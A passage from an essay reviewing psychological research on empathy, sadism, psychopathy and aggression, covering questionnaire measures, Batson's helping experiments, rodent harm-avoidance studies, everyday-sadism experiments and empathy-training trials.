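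Other forms of aggression do go with poorer understanding. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Association Between Theory of Mind and Aggression* covers 83 studies with 41,650 participants from 18 countries and reports a correlation of −.15, but again none for bullying. In their review of earlier research, Imuta and colleagues mention that aggressive children often see hostility where there is none, which may partly explain the difference. A girl who thinks somebody bumped into her on purpose may hit back. She would probably stop if she understood it was an accident, whereas a bully has no such misunderstanding to correct.

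### Whether the questionnaires are to blame

A defender of the conventional view could reply that empathy restrains people strongly, but that questionnaires measure it too poorly to show this. Random error does weaken correlations. If the true correlation between empathy and aggression were −.5, and the questionnaire correlated only .22 with people's actual empathy, a researcher would find a correlation of just −.11, even with a perfect measure of aggression.

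Questionnaires may be even worse at measuring cognitive empathy. In *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019) pooled 85 studies in which 14,327 people rated their own cognitive empathy and took tests of it, such as recognising emotions. The self-ratings accounted for about 1% of the variation in test performance, a correlation of around .1. People's ratings of their affective empathy predicted their performance on these tests about equally well. Someone who agrees that he can usually tell how people are feeling may be reporting his confidence rather than his ability.

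So the reply is a strong objection to any conclusion about cognitive empathy that relies on questionnaires. But it also implies that better measurement should reveal a stronger link with aggression. In the analysis of theory of mind, the effects were instead largest in studies that used self-report questionnaires, and smaller in those that used tests or asked parents, teachers or classmates. Questionnaires can exaggerate a correlation as well as hide one, because a person who wants to look good will claim to be kind and deny getting into fights.

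Self-reports of affective empathy are harder to check than self-reports of emotion recognition, which can be compared with scores on a test that has right answers. No such test exists for how sad a stranger's sadness makes you. People may or may not know this about themselves better than they know how well they read faces.

Most empathy questionnaires also have a problem that more accurate answers to the same questions wouldn't solve. Their scales run from a lot of empathy to none, so they stop at zero on the welfare weight *w*. A man who doesn't care that his neighbour is in pain and a man who is delighted about it therefore get the same bottom score.

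### Measuring indifference and enjoyment separately

In 2016, David Vachon and Donald Lynam published the Affective and Cognitive Measure of Empathy, a questionnaire that measures enjoyment of other people's distress as well as empathy. People rate 36 statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Twelve of the statements are about understanding emotions. Another twelve measure *affective resonance*, with items such as "I enjoy making others happy", and the last twelve measure *affective dissonance*, with items such as "I enjoy seeing strangers get scared" and "Sometimes it's funny to see people get humiliated". UC San Diego lists all the statements and the scoring rules.

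All twelve items on the dissonance scale are reverse-scored, so a high score means little dissonance. Scores range from 12, for a person who strongly agrees with every item, to 60, for a person who strongly disagrees with every item.

| Attitude to other people | Resonance score | Dissonance score |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about them (*w* above zero) | High | High |
| Indifferent (*w* = 0) | Low | High |
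| Enjoys their suffering (*w* below zero) | Low | Low |

The resonance scale separates a caring person from one who enjoys others' suffering and one who doesn't mind it, and the dissonance scale separates those two from each other. Real people will fit these types less neatly, so a man who adores his friends and likes frightening strangers could agree with many statements on both scales. Despite its name, the resonance scale measures concern more than shared feeling. Several of its items are about helping people or caring whether they are happy, which someone could do without feeling what they feel.

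Vachon and Lynam wanted a questionnaire that would predict aggression better than the older ones, and the dissonance scale contributed most to its success. But that scale partly measures aggression itself. Someone who agrees with "I think it's fun to push people around once and a while" is admitting to pushing people around, so it isn't surprising if he also scores high on aggression. The resonance scale has a milder version of the problem, since one item is about stopping quickly when you notice you are hurting someone. If people who agree with it are less aggressive, this hardly shows that feeling for a victim stops them.

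*Disentangling Counter-Empathy* also points out that the dissonance scale mixes enjoyment of others' distress with a readiness to cause it. Someone may laugh when a pompous colleague slips on the ice but never consider pouring water on the path, and only a person who would pour the water is predisposed to cruelty in the strict sense.

Even so, it is useful to know whether measuring enjoyment adds anything to measuring lack of concern. Gojković, Dostanić and Đurić (2022), in *Structure of Darkness*, gave the questionnaire to 263 school and university students in Serbia. They also measured the "dark triad", three unpleasant traits: psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, which is a cynical readiness to manipulate people. They split narcissism into a wish for admiration and an aggressive, belittling side called rivalry. A high dissonance score meant more dissonance in this study, unlike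 in the original scoring.

Dissonance correlated .64 with psychopathy and .76 with rivalry. Resonance correlated negatively with both traits, but slightly less strongly, at −.52 and −.63. Cognitive empathy was practically unrelated to psychopathy. Gojković and colleagues then calculated how closely each pair of traits was linked after controlling for all the others. Psychopathy's link with dissonance shrank to .29 and its link with resonance to −.13. They concluded that feeling the wrong emotion defined high antagonism better than failing to feel the right one.

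Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, surveyed 318 adults online before training language models to give similar answers. They analysed the 277 people with complete data, using a method that drops predictors which add little. They kept dissonance reverse-scored, so a negative coefficient means that people with the predicted trait enjoy others' suffering more. For psychopathy, the coefficient was −.31 for dissonance and −.13 for resonance. For the three dark traits combined, the coefficients were −.25 and −.08, but for Machiavellianism both were −.20.

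The two studies use different statistics, but in both, enjoyment of suffering is more closely related to psychopathy than missing concern is. Their results are less consistent about which trait is central. Both studies drew networks in which each trait is a point and the lines between points show how closely the traits are connected. In their abstract, Lulla and colleagues identify dissonance as the central deficit connecting the dark traits, and in their discussion they present this as a replication of the Serbian result. Their own network doesn't support this, because when they added up each trait's connections to the others, resonance came first with 1.21, followed by psychopathy with 1.07 and dissonance with 1.00.

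In the Serbian study, dissonance had the shortest paths to the other traits and most often lay on the path between two others. Rivalry ranked first by total connections, but Lulla and colleagues didn't measure it. Resonance was the most redundant trait, meaning that removing it would lose the least information. A trait's position in a network depends on which other traits the researchers include, so it is a poor guide to what makes people cruel.

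Lulla and colleagues also had people gamble, play a competitive game, judge moral dilemmas and decide whether to lie for money. None of this behaviour helped predict psychopathy once the two emotional scales, age and gender were in the model. Lying was weakly associated with narcissism. But the lies that hurt the other player also earned the liar money, so telling them could reflect indifference as easily as cruelty.

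Dissonance does correlate with some behaviour. In a computer task in *Examining motivational profiles in the dark personality tetrad*, participants could approach unpleasant or pleasant images, often with points at stake, and those with more dissonance were more willing to approach the unpleasant ones. But approaching an image doesn't hurt anyone. To find out who would give something up to make another person suffer, researchers need laboratory tasks that offer that choice.

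### Dark empaths

A correlation across a whole sample can hide a small group of people who have unpleasant traits and plenty of empathy. Nadja Heym and her colleagues looked for such people, whom they called "dark empaths", by using latent profile analysis to sort 991 participants into groups with similar patterns of scores. One group combined dark traits with low empathy, as the conventional view would predict. The dark empaths scored high on dark traits and on both cognitive and affective empathy. The other two groups were ordinary people and highly empathic people with few dark traits.

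Galán, Gerber and colleagues (2026) write in *Dark Empaths and Intimate Partner Violence* that the dark empaths in Heym and colleagues' study were more sociable and agreeable than the dark group with low empathy, and had better wellbeing. The two groups were about equally antagonistic in several other ways, including manipulativeness. Heym and colleagues didn't study violence, however, so they could not tell whether empathy restrained the dark empaths from it.

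Galán and colleagues surveyed 324 adults, mostly women living in Spain, about how they treat their partners. They recruited them by sending acquaintances a link to pass on. They added sadism to the three dark traits and again found four groups. This time the group that combined dark traits with high empathy was high only in cognitive empathy, and it had just 14 members, twelve women and two men.

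The 14 dark empaths had the highest average for monitoring and controlling a partner online, for instance by checking when the partner had last used an app. They did this significantly more than the two groups without strong dark traits, but not significantly more than the 88 people with dark traits and low empathy, who had the highest average for physical violence. With only 14 people in a group, even a fairly large difference can fail to reach statistical significance, so the study can't establish that the dark empaths were less violent than the others or equally violent.

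The correlations in the full sample are more reliable. Affective empathy was slightly lower in people with stronger dark traits, with correlations from −.14 to −.27. Cognitive empathy was almost uncorrelated with those traits (−.03 to .03), but it had small positive correlations with online abuse, psychological violence and negotiating during arguments. Understanding a partner might help someone settle a quarrel, but it might also help them win it by saying something very hurtful. Galán and colleagues point out that they didn't ask whether anyone had used empathy in this way.

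The existence of dark empaths is only weak evidence against the idea that empathy excludes cruelty. Latent profile analysis will divide a sample into groups even when people differ only by degree. The dark empaths in Heym's study also rated their own empathy, and manipulative people may judge it poorly or report it dishonestly. And since the scores describe feelings about people in general, we can't infer from them whether a dark empath feels anything for the person he is hurting at the time.

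### Psychopathy

The evidence that people with psychopathy lack empathy is weaker than their reputation suggests, even though they are the usual example of what happens when empathy is missing. The findings depend heavily on how researchers identify psychopathy.

Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, pooled data on 15,016 adults from 72 articles. All the studies of empathy used the same questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. People with more psychopathic traits reported less concern for others (−.29) and less inclination to take another person's perspective (−.22). They also reported slightly less personal distress (−.14), although that part of the questionnaire is mostly about coping badly in emergencies. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a meta-analysis of the dark triad, reports a similar figure for psychopathy and affective empathy (−.35). For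 cognitive empathy, about 94% of the variation between studies reflected real differences and not chance, so an average would not mean much.

These correlations are roughly two or three times as large as those between empathy and aggression. But three quarters of Burghart and Mier's samples came from the general population. Most of those people had not committed serious crimes, and many had rated both their own psychopathic traits and empathy.

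In prisons and courts, a trained assessor usually scores psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist, drawing on an interview and the person's records. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of people assessed this way. According to Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, which summarises their 2025 article, 89% of the studies' 1,672 statistical results on empathy and emotion recognition were not significant. The reviewers concluded that there was little evidence that psychopathic people lack empathy, and suggested that flexible analysis might explain many of the positive findings.

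Counting non-significant results can be misleading, because small studies often miss real effects. The 66 studies averaged about 87 participants. A study of that size would miss a true correlation of −.2 slightly over half the time, but it would detect Burghart and Mier's −.29 nearly four times out of five. If the link in offenders were generally that strong, far more than 11% of the results should have been significant. A weak link, or one limited to certain kinds of empathy, is still possible. Larsen and colleagues could not calculate an average effect because more than a third of the studies did not report enough statistics.

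Their review also shows how easily the argument becomes circular. One of the twenty items on the checklist is callousness and lack of empathy. An assessor who finds a prisoner cold gives him a higher psychopathy score, and others may later cite the diagnosis as evidence that he has no empathy. When people with high scores do as well as others on the tests, the assessor may have misjudged their abilities, or the tests may have missed something the assessor saw.

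Brain imaging can study empathy without relying on self-report. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues showed offenders films of people being hurt or comforted, and found that psychopathic offenders responded more strongly when asked to empathise. Keysers and Gazzola started from this finding. Burghart and Mier describe a similar result from a 2017 study, in which Nicole Arbuckle and Matthew Shane asked 22 parolees to increase their concern while looking at pictures of people in pain. Activity rose in brain areas associated with affective empathy, including in parolees with high psychopathy scores, although such a small sample can't have included many of them.

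In 2013, Jean Decety and colleagues showed 121 male prisoners pictures of painful injuries and asked them to imagine the injury happening to themselves or to somebody else. When the most psychopathic men imagined being hurt themselves, their brains responded in the usual way. When they imagined somebody else being hurt, areas that normally respond to pain were less active. Among these men, those with the coldest and most manipulative personalities also had more activity in the ventral striatum, which is involved in reward. This might mean that they enjoyed the thought, but the ventral striatum also responds to things that are merely surprising or important.

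The instructions in the two 2013 studies may explain some of the difference, since imagining somebody else's injury is not quite the same as trying to feel with them. If Meffert is right, at least some psychopathic people have the capacity that is supposed to be a safeguard, but it would not help a victim unless something prompted the psychopathic person to use it.

The surveys that measured dissonance suggest that many people with psychopathic traits get some pleasure from hurting others, whereas the standard picture of a psychopathic person is someone indifferent who will hurt others for personal gain. A lack of empathy alone would not explain that pleasure.

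### Autism

Autism suggests that low cognitive empathy is not enough to make people cruel. Many autistic people find it harder than others to work out what someone is thinking or feeling, but autistic people are not known for cruelty, and many are very upset to learn that they have hurt someone. Researchers often describe them as having low cognitive empathy but fairly normal affective empathy, which is nearly the reverse of the usual description of psychopathy.

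The philosopher Jeanette Kennett built an argument on this contrast in "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002). Many autistic people can't easily put themselves in another person's place, but they are conscientious, and some are stricter about fairness and rules than the people around them. Kennett concluded that conscience cannot depend on that ability. She thought the difference is that autistic people care about doing what they have reason to do, and psychopathic people don't. She took this to favour Immanuel Kant, who based morality on reason and duty, over Hume, who based it on sympathy.

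Kennett's argument works well against the claim that cruelty comes from a failure to understand others, but it is less convincing against Hume. If an autistic man's affective empathy is intact, he may feel for his sister as soon as he knows that she is sad, and he could be careful with her because of that feeling. To rule this out, Kennett would need people who neither understand nor share others' feelings and are still conscientious. Such people may well exist, since autistic people vary widely, but researchers cannot identify them from group averages.

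Those averages are open to doubt. *Empathy Measurement in Autistic and Non-autistic Adults*, a review of the tests, concludes that it is unknown whether differences in scores represent real differences in empathy, and warns of an "alarming tendency" to use such measures to characterise vulnerable people before anyone has properly validated them. An autistic woman who agrees that she has a hard time reading people's emotions may be judging herself more honestly than most people, who overrate their own ability.

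An autistic man who tells his sister that her new haircut looks bad may be like the caring agent in the earlier example, which did harm only because it underestimated how much its action would hurt. If she tells him that the remark hurt her, he can apologise and avoid criticising her next haircut.

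## Laboratory experiments and training trials

Experimenters test whether feeling empathy for people makes anyone gentler with them, a question surveys cannot settle. They arouse empathy in randomly chosen participants and compare their behaviour with that of the others. Usually, they have all the participants read or hear about a person in trouble, but ask half to imagine how that person feels and the other half to stay objective.

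### Helping or leaving

Daniel Batson wanted to know whether people who help a suffering stranger do it for the stranger's sake or to relieve their own discomfort. In his best-known experiment, from 1981, he had 44 female students watch a young woman called Elaine on a monitor. They believed she was receiving real electric shocks. Elaine appeared unusually sensitive to them, and the experimenter asked each student whether she would take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place.

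Some of the students could leave if they refused to take the shocks for Elaine, and the others would have to stay and watch. Batson told some students that Elaine's values and interests were very like their own and others that they were very different, because he expected students to feel more concern for someone similar. The table shows the percentage who offered to take the shocks.

| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
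|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

If the students only wanted to end their own distress, they should have helped less when they could leave. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* reports that they helped less when Elaine seemed different from them, but not when she seemed similar. Each percentage comes from 11 students, so the 18% is two people. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes a variant in which participants reported their feelings. When leaving was easy, those who felt mostly sympathetic and tender agreed to take more shocks than those who felt mostly alarmed and upset.

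These results count against the argument from shared pain. People who only wanted to end their own discomfort tended to leave when they could. A torturer can usually escape his discomfort too, by looking away, putting on music or giving the job to an assistant.

Batson wrote in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) that 35 years of experiments had given "quite strong support" to his claim that empathic concern produces a genuine wish for the other person's welfare. Robert Cialdini and his colleagues argued in 1997 that we instead help people in whom we see something of ourselves. They found that concern no longer predicted helping once they accounted for this feeling of "oneness". An experiment that used similarity to arouse concern may therefore have increased helping through oneness instead.

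People may also help in order to look good. Archer et al. (1981), in *The Role of Dispositional Empathy*, gave women false readings of their bodily arousal during a broadcast about someone in need. High readings led to more help, but only from women who were generally empathic and thought the experimenter knew their readings.

A 1986 experiment by Jim Fultz and colleagues seemed to rule this explanation out, because students who had imagined a lonely stranger's feelings offered to help even when they thought nobody would know. *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation* (McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough, 2024) repeated the experiment with 280 undergraduates. The instructions mostly changed what the students reported as intended, but did not significantly change whether they helped. Students who felt more empathy did help more, but this is a correlation, so it has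 the same weakness as the surveys.

Experiments with money also produced conflicting results. In *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* (2019), people who did a perspective-taking exercise gave a stranger no more real money than other people did. In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions* (2016), participants saw the recipient suffering and gave away over 70% of what they had. Seeing suffering may move people more than being told to imagine it.

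*Emotion regulation of others' positive and negative emotions* summarises an experiment in which Batson asked participants to divide two tasks, one more desirable than the other, between themselves and someone else. Imagining the other person's feelings made participants more likely to give that person the better task, but imagining *themselves* in the person's position did not. Camassa's parents encouraged the second kind of imagining when they asked how he would feel if his sister did the same to him. Their question may still work better on a child who has just hit someone than on an adult dividing up tasks.

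### Refraining from harm

None of the participants in these experiments was hurting the person in need. A student who takes Elaine's shocks, for example, is helping someone whom another person is hurting. To work as a safeguard against cruelty, empathy has to make people stop hurting others, and fewer experiments test that.

In 2013, Côté, Piff and Willer ran an online game in which participants could redistribute money at the expense of one member of a group. Richer participants took less from this person if they had first empathised with someone disadvantaged in the group. In *Two replications of an investigation on empathy and utilitarian judgement* (2017), Babcock, Li and colleagues reported two large preregistered replications, for which they published their plan before collecting the data. One found no effect and the other agreed with the original. The combined results did not rule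 out an effect as strong as the one Côté and his colleagues had reported. Empathy may therefore sometimes make people take less from somebody, but losing experimental dollars is very different from being in pain.

Empathy may also soften people towards those who have wronged them. In *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims' evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes* (2026), 27 participants judged a 90–10 division that treated them unfairly. When the experimenters had aroused concern for the person responsible, participants' moral outrage was almost one standard deviation lower. People who are less outraged are probably less likely to punish to excess, which is cruelty in Seneca's sense. But the participants also thought the division was fairer, so concern for a wrongdoer may lead people to excuse the wrong.

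*Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues, 2020) reports the clearest experiment on refraining from harm. Each rat chose between two levers that gave equal amounts of food. Once a rat preferred one lever, pressing it also shocked the feet of a neighbouring rat. The rats then used that lever less, whatever their sex and whether or not they knew the neighbour, though some changed their behaviour much more than others. Rats that had felt shocks themselves avoided it more. The rats still used the harmful lever less when it gave two pellets and the other lever gave one, but not when it gave three.

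An animal with a small positive welfare weight would behave this way, but so would one that merely found its neighbour's distress unpleasant. The rats had no equivalent of Batson's easy escape, so the experiment could not separate concern from personal distress. Christian Keysers, one of the researchers, told Neuroscience News that the team did not know whether the rats' motive was selfish or altruistic. Many experiments on helping in rodents have the same problem. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a 2024 review of 80 studies, counted 37 with helping tasks, all of which exposed an animal to something unpleasant, such as a shock or a soaking.

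The rats stopped sparing their neighbours when the researchers deactivated part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that responds to pain in humans. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, had already found cells there that fire both when a rat is in pain and when it sees another rat receive a shock. These cells look like a mechanism for shared pain, but *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events* suggests that some of them may instead direct attention to whatever is important. If so, deactivating the region could have made the rats pay less attention to their neighbours, leaving them little reason to avoid the lever.

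James Blair's violence inhibition mechanism requires only that the victim's distress be unpleasant, so the rats' behavior fits his theory whatever their motive was. It also shows the mechanism's limit, because a slightly larger meal overcame the rats' restraint.

### Harm done for somebody's sake

Anneke Buffone and Michael Poulin, of the University at Buffalo, tested whether concern for one person could lead people to hurt another who had done nothing wrong. In *Empathy, Target Distress, and Neurohormone Genes Interact to Predict Aggression for Others* (2014), 162 students read a letter supposedly from another student, who had just bought a car and had never been so short of money. The writer was frightened in one version and fairly sure things would improve in the other. Half the readers imagined the writer's feelings and half kept to the facts.

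The students then learned that the writer would compete against someone else in a maths contest for $20. The experimenters said they were studying the effects of pain on mental performance, and asked each student to choose how much hot sauce, up to three teaspoons, the competitor would have to eat. The table gives the average number of teaspoons they chose, and the differences are small.

| | Imagined the writer's feelings | Kept to the facts |
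|---|---|---|
| Writer frightened | 1.85 | 1.29 |
| Writer unworried | 1.46 | 1.82 |

Buffone and Poulin emphasise the top row, where readers who imagined the frightened writer's feelings chose about half a teaspoon more than those who kept to the facts. Poulin says in the University at Buffalo's *Can love make us mean?* (2014) that neither anger nor a feeling of personal threat explains the difference. But the psychologist Tom Farsides, whose figures the table converts into teaspoons, notes in *Can empathy foster baseless aggression?* (2015) that people who kept to the facts about an unworried writer chose nearly as much. Empathy may not have made anyone harsher. Perhaps the readers who kept to the facts about a frightened writer instead held back for some reason. It is hard to tell without a group that had read no letter. Farsides also found no report that anyone had checked whether the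 instructions changed how much empathy readers felt.

Buffone and Poulin's other study gives their claim even less support. They asked 69 students to remember a conflict involving someone they cared about, and counted the ways each student had confronted the other party. Empathy did not significantly predict confrontation when the conflict had been emotionally harmful. When it had been fairly harmless, more empathic students confronted the other party in *fewer* ways. The count was also a poor measure of aggression, because it included calling the police.

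Even if the hot-sauce result is real, it doesn't show that empathy made anyone want the competitor to suffer, because the sauce would handicap the competitor and so help the writer win $20. Similarly, in the case of Anna and Boris, an agent that is indifferent to Boris hurts him for Anna's sake. A better experiment would include a group who expected the competitor to eat the sauce after the contest, when it could no longer help the writer. If empathic students still chose more sauce, that would suggest ill will toward the competitor.

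The evidence that empathy leads to unfairness is better. Batson et al. (1995), in *Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism*, told participants about Sheri Summers, a fictional child with a terminal illness who was waiting for help from a charity. They could move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. Nearly three quarters of those who had imagined her feelings moved her, compared with about a third of those who had tried to stay objective.

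*Paradoxes of person‐centred care* attributes such results partly to empathy fixing people's attention on one person, so that they forget the others. That can't be the whole explanation, because in Batson's other experiment, participants who favoured the person they felt for did so even though they agreed with everyone else that favouritism was less fair and less moral. Concern can also override honesty. When Lupoli et al. (2017) asked people to give feedback on a badly written essay, those they had led to feel compassion for the writer told more kind lies about it.

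Batson's participants had no reason to wish the other children ill, but favouring one child would still have made the others wait longer. Bloom's complaint that empathy favours the one person we can picture therefore has good experimental support. His larger claim, that empathy is a force for atrocity, needs much more evidence than the waiting-list and hot-sauce experiments provide.

### Unfair players, rival fans and orders

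Empathy can also weaken or turn into something like its opposite, depending on who is in pain. In 2006, Tania Singer and her colleagues had 32 volunteers play a money game with two actors, one who played fairly and one who played unfairly. They then scanned the volunteers' brains while each actor received painful stimulation. Both men and women responded empathically to the fair player's pain. As *Learning Empathy Through Virtual Reality* describes, men responded much less to the unfair player's pain, and a brain area related to reward became active instead. Women still responded empathically to the unfair player's pain, even though they disliked that player.

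The study had only 16 men and 16 women, so the sex difference may well have been due to chance. *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness* notes that a meta-analysis did not support the related idea that women are more forgiving. The men's result still matters because they were ordinary volunteers with no history of violence. They had just responded to the fair player's pain, so if they did enjoy the unfair player's pain, it was not because they lacked the capacity for empathy.

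In *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering* (2010), Hein, Silani and colleagues, including Batson, studied football fans who saw a fan of their own team or of a rival team in pain. Unlike the unfair player, the rival fans had done nothing to annoy the participants. Each participant could then reduce the other fan's pain by accepting some of it himself. According to Medical Xpress (2010), activity in the anterior insula, which responds both to one's own pain and to other people's, best predicted whether a participant would help a fan of his own team. *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy* reports that when a rival was in pain, the ventral striatum was more active instead.

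As with the prisoners in Decety's study, activity in that brain region might mean pleasure or just interest. And a fan who won't take a shock for a rival isn't being cruel to him. But the experiment does show how little it takes to reduce concern. *Empathy-motivated helping* (2006) found that empathy did more to make people help members of their own group than members of another, even when the researchers had just invented the groups.

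Orders can also reduce people's response to a victim. In 2020, Emilie Caspar and her colleagues let volunteers give another person real, mildly painful shocks in exchange for a little money. Sometimes the volunteers decided for themselves and sometimes the experimenter told them what to do. Their brains responded less to the victim's pain when they were obeying. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), Caspar's group suggests that this happened because the volunteers had lost the power to decide. But in the group's new experiment, people who gave the orders had complete power to decide and still responded to the victim's pain no more than those who merely passed the orders on, which complicates this explanation.

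These volunteers may still have disliked hurting people. In *Psychopathic traits mediate guilt-related anterior midcingulate activity under authority pressure* (2021), which used virtual scenes, participants who were free to choose took the harmful role in only 17% of the trials where it was available. Participants under orders carried out harmful orders about a tenth of a second more slowly than neutral ones. This might reflect reluctance, but such a short delay would have done little to protect a victim.

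Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s offer more encouraging evidence. When the supposed victim was out of sight in another room, about 65% of participants continued to the highest shock. When they had to press his hand onto a metal plate to give the shock, only 30% did. Being close to a victim's suffering seems to have made many people stop, though some may have stopped to avoid the sight of it or because they felt more responsible, rather than out of empathy.

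### Working for the chance to hurt someone

In most of the experiments so far, people had some reason to cause harm besides the harm itself. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) looked for people who are attracted to harming others for its own sake. They told 71 psychology students that the study was about tolerance for challenging jobs, and offered them a choice of killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring ice water. The killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound. Beside it were three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades, so none were harmed.

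Nineteen students chose to kill bugs, 19 to help kill them, 24 to clean toilets and nine to endure ice water. The bug killers had the highest average score on a questionnaire about enjoying hurting others. Each standard deviation increase in that score roughly doubled the odds of choosing to kill, but the result was statistically significant only when the researchers controlled for gender and fear of bugs.

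The choice alone is weak evidence of cruelty, because someone indifferent to bugs has good reason to prefer killing them to cleaning a toilet. The students' ratings of their own feelings are more informative. Among the more sadistic students, those who had killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who had chosen another task. Among the less sadistic students, the two groups reported similar pleasure. But the students had picked their own tasks, so those who killed bugs may have been in a better mood to begin with. In *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games*, sadism was linked to positive mood after a violent game, but about as strongly after a non-violent one.

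In their second experiment, Buckels and her colleagues tested whether people would do tedious work to hurt someone. Another 71 students played a reaction-speed game against an opponent who did not exist. The winner of each round could blast the loser with noise of up to 90 decibels for up to five seconds. The opponent never blasted the students, so they had nothing to retaliate for. Some students could blast the opponent straight away. The others first had to count how often a certain letter appeared in several paragraphs of nonsense, but could skip both the counting and the blast.

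When participants could blast noise without working for it, sadism (r = .57) and psychopathy (r = .62) both predicted louder and longer blasts. When they had to work for it, the correlations were .40 for sadism and .22 for psychopathy. We would expect this pattern if psychopathic people are mostly indifferent to others' welfare and sadistic people place negative weight on it.

The sample is too small to establish this, though. Buckels and colleagues write in their abstract that "only sadists were willing to work" to hurt an innocent person. But when they controlled for the other dark traits, sadism's effect missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = .08), and *p* rose to .14 when they left out gender. Their statistics imply that this analysis included only about 27 of the 39 students who had to work. The difference between .40 and .22 could easily be chance in a group that size.

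Larger studies have since supported the general idea. In *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (2019), David Chester and colleagues reported eight studies with 2,255 participants in total. More sadistic people were more aggressive towards both innocent people and those who had provoked them, and they enjoyed the aggression more at the time. Their pleasure depended on believing that the victim had suffered, which fits Max Scheler's account of the cruel man. Afterwards, however, the more sadistic participants felt worse.

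A lack of empathy doesn't seem to explain this attraction. In *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, people who enjoy others' emotional suffering reported more pleasure at descriptions of such harm, and more willingness to inflict it, even after the researchers controlled for empathy. Sadistic people may also lack some of the ordinary aversion to unpleasant things. Most people startle more strongly at a sudden noise while looking at a disturbing picture, but in *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy*, this effect was weaker in people with more sadistic or psychopathic traits. A sadistic person could therefore want to cause pain and also feel less of the discomfort that would restrain them.

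### Training people to feel more

If empathy restrains people, training that increases it should make them less harmful, but empathy is hard to increase. *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* (Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets, 2025) reports five preregistered studies with 4,776 people. The studies tested short exercises intended to increase empathy for members of other groups, including some that taught participants that empathy is unlimited or that people can develop more of it. Earlier studies had found that such exercises worked. In these five, they could lower empathy but not raise it.

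Longer training has done somewhat better. *Effectiveness of mindfulness-based interventions on empathy*, a 2022 meta-analysis, found that mindfulness courses taught in person increased empathy by about .41 standard deviations, enough to move an average person above roughly 66% of untrained people. Courses taught online had no significant effect, although only two studies had tested them. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* (2023) found that training through an app produced very small gains in empathy and no significant gain in compassion. The compassion result is discouraging because compassion is the reaction that kept Batson's participants from leaving.

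Feelings and behaviour don't always change together. In *Can Text Messages Increase Empathy and Prosocial Behavior?*, a randomised trial with 90 people, those who received messages encouraging empathy behaved more helpfully but rated themselves as less empathic. They may have started to hold themselves to a higher standard.

The hardest test of empathy training is whether it stops people who have already done serious harm from doing it again. Prison programmes for sexual offenders have often included victim-empathy work, such as writing a letter from the victim's point of view or acting out the offence in the victim's role. In 2005, Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon pooled 82 studies that followed sexual offenders over time and found that a lack of victim empathy had little or no relationship with reoffending. If that is right, increasing victim empathy probably would not reduce reoffending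 much.

In 2017, Aidan Mews and colleagues compared 2,562 men who had taken the main treatment programme for sexual offenders in English and Welsh prisons with 13,219 similar men who had not. Over an average of about eight years, 10% of the treated men committed another sexual offence, compared with 8% of the others. The researchers had not assigned men to treatment at random, so the groups may have differed in ways they couldn't measure, and the programme covered much more than empathy. Still, the results give no sign that empathy training is a powerful safeguard against reoffending.

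Meetings between offenders and their actual victims have a better record. A 2013 review of ten randomised trials by Heather Strang and colleagues found that such meetings modestly reduced repeat offending. An offender who hears his victim describe the crime may feel concern for her, but he may also feel ashamed or want to keep a promise he made in front of his family. The trials don't show which of these reduces reoffending.

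School programmes have had mixed results. In Roots of Empathy, a parent and baby visit a class throughout the year, and the children learn to work out what the baby is feeling. In a randomised trial in Manitoba, teachers reported less aggression in the classes that took part, and the benefit lasted three years. A later trial in Northern Ireland found small improvements in behaviour at the end of the programme but no good evidence that they lasted. Teachers knew which classes had taken part, so their hopes for the programme may have biased their reports.

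KiVa, a Finnish anti-bullying programme, reduced bullying in a randomised trial with 78 schools. It tries to increase children's empathy for victims, and a later analysis by Claire Garandeau and colleagues found that it raised affective empathy but not cognitive empathy. But KiVa also teaches classmates to defend victims and teachers to confront bullies. A bully may stop because he feels sorry for his victim or because his classmates no longer laugh. To find out whether empathy made the difference, researchers would have to compare the full programme with a version that leaves out the empathy lessons.

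### What a permitted harm can stand for

Researchers can't let participants do serious harm, so they use substitutes such as noise, hot sauce and coffee grinders for killing bugs. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (2023) points out that killing a bug is irreversible, while a mild shock soon passes. But people consider it more acceptable to harm animals than humans, and killing a bug is probably less distressing than torturing a person. According to *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, participants who felt more similar to the bugs killed fewer of them.

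Such substitutes can show whether someone will give something up to hurt a stranger. A student who counts letters in nonsense text for the chance to blast an innocent opponent with noise gains nothing obvious from it. Because the noise is mild, fear of punishment hardly affects the choice, which makes it easier to interpret. A few students may have hoped that the noise would distract the opponent or found the game dull without it. Researchers could check by offering a painless way to distract the opponent that requires equally tedious work.

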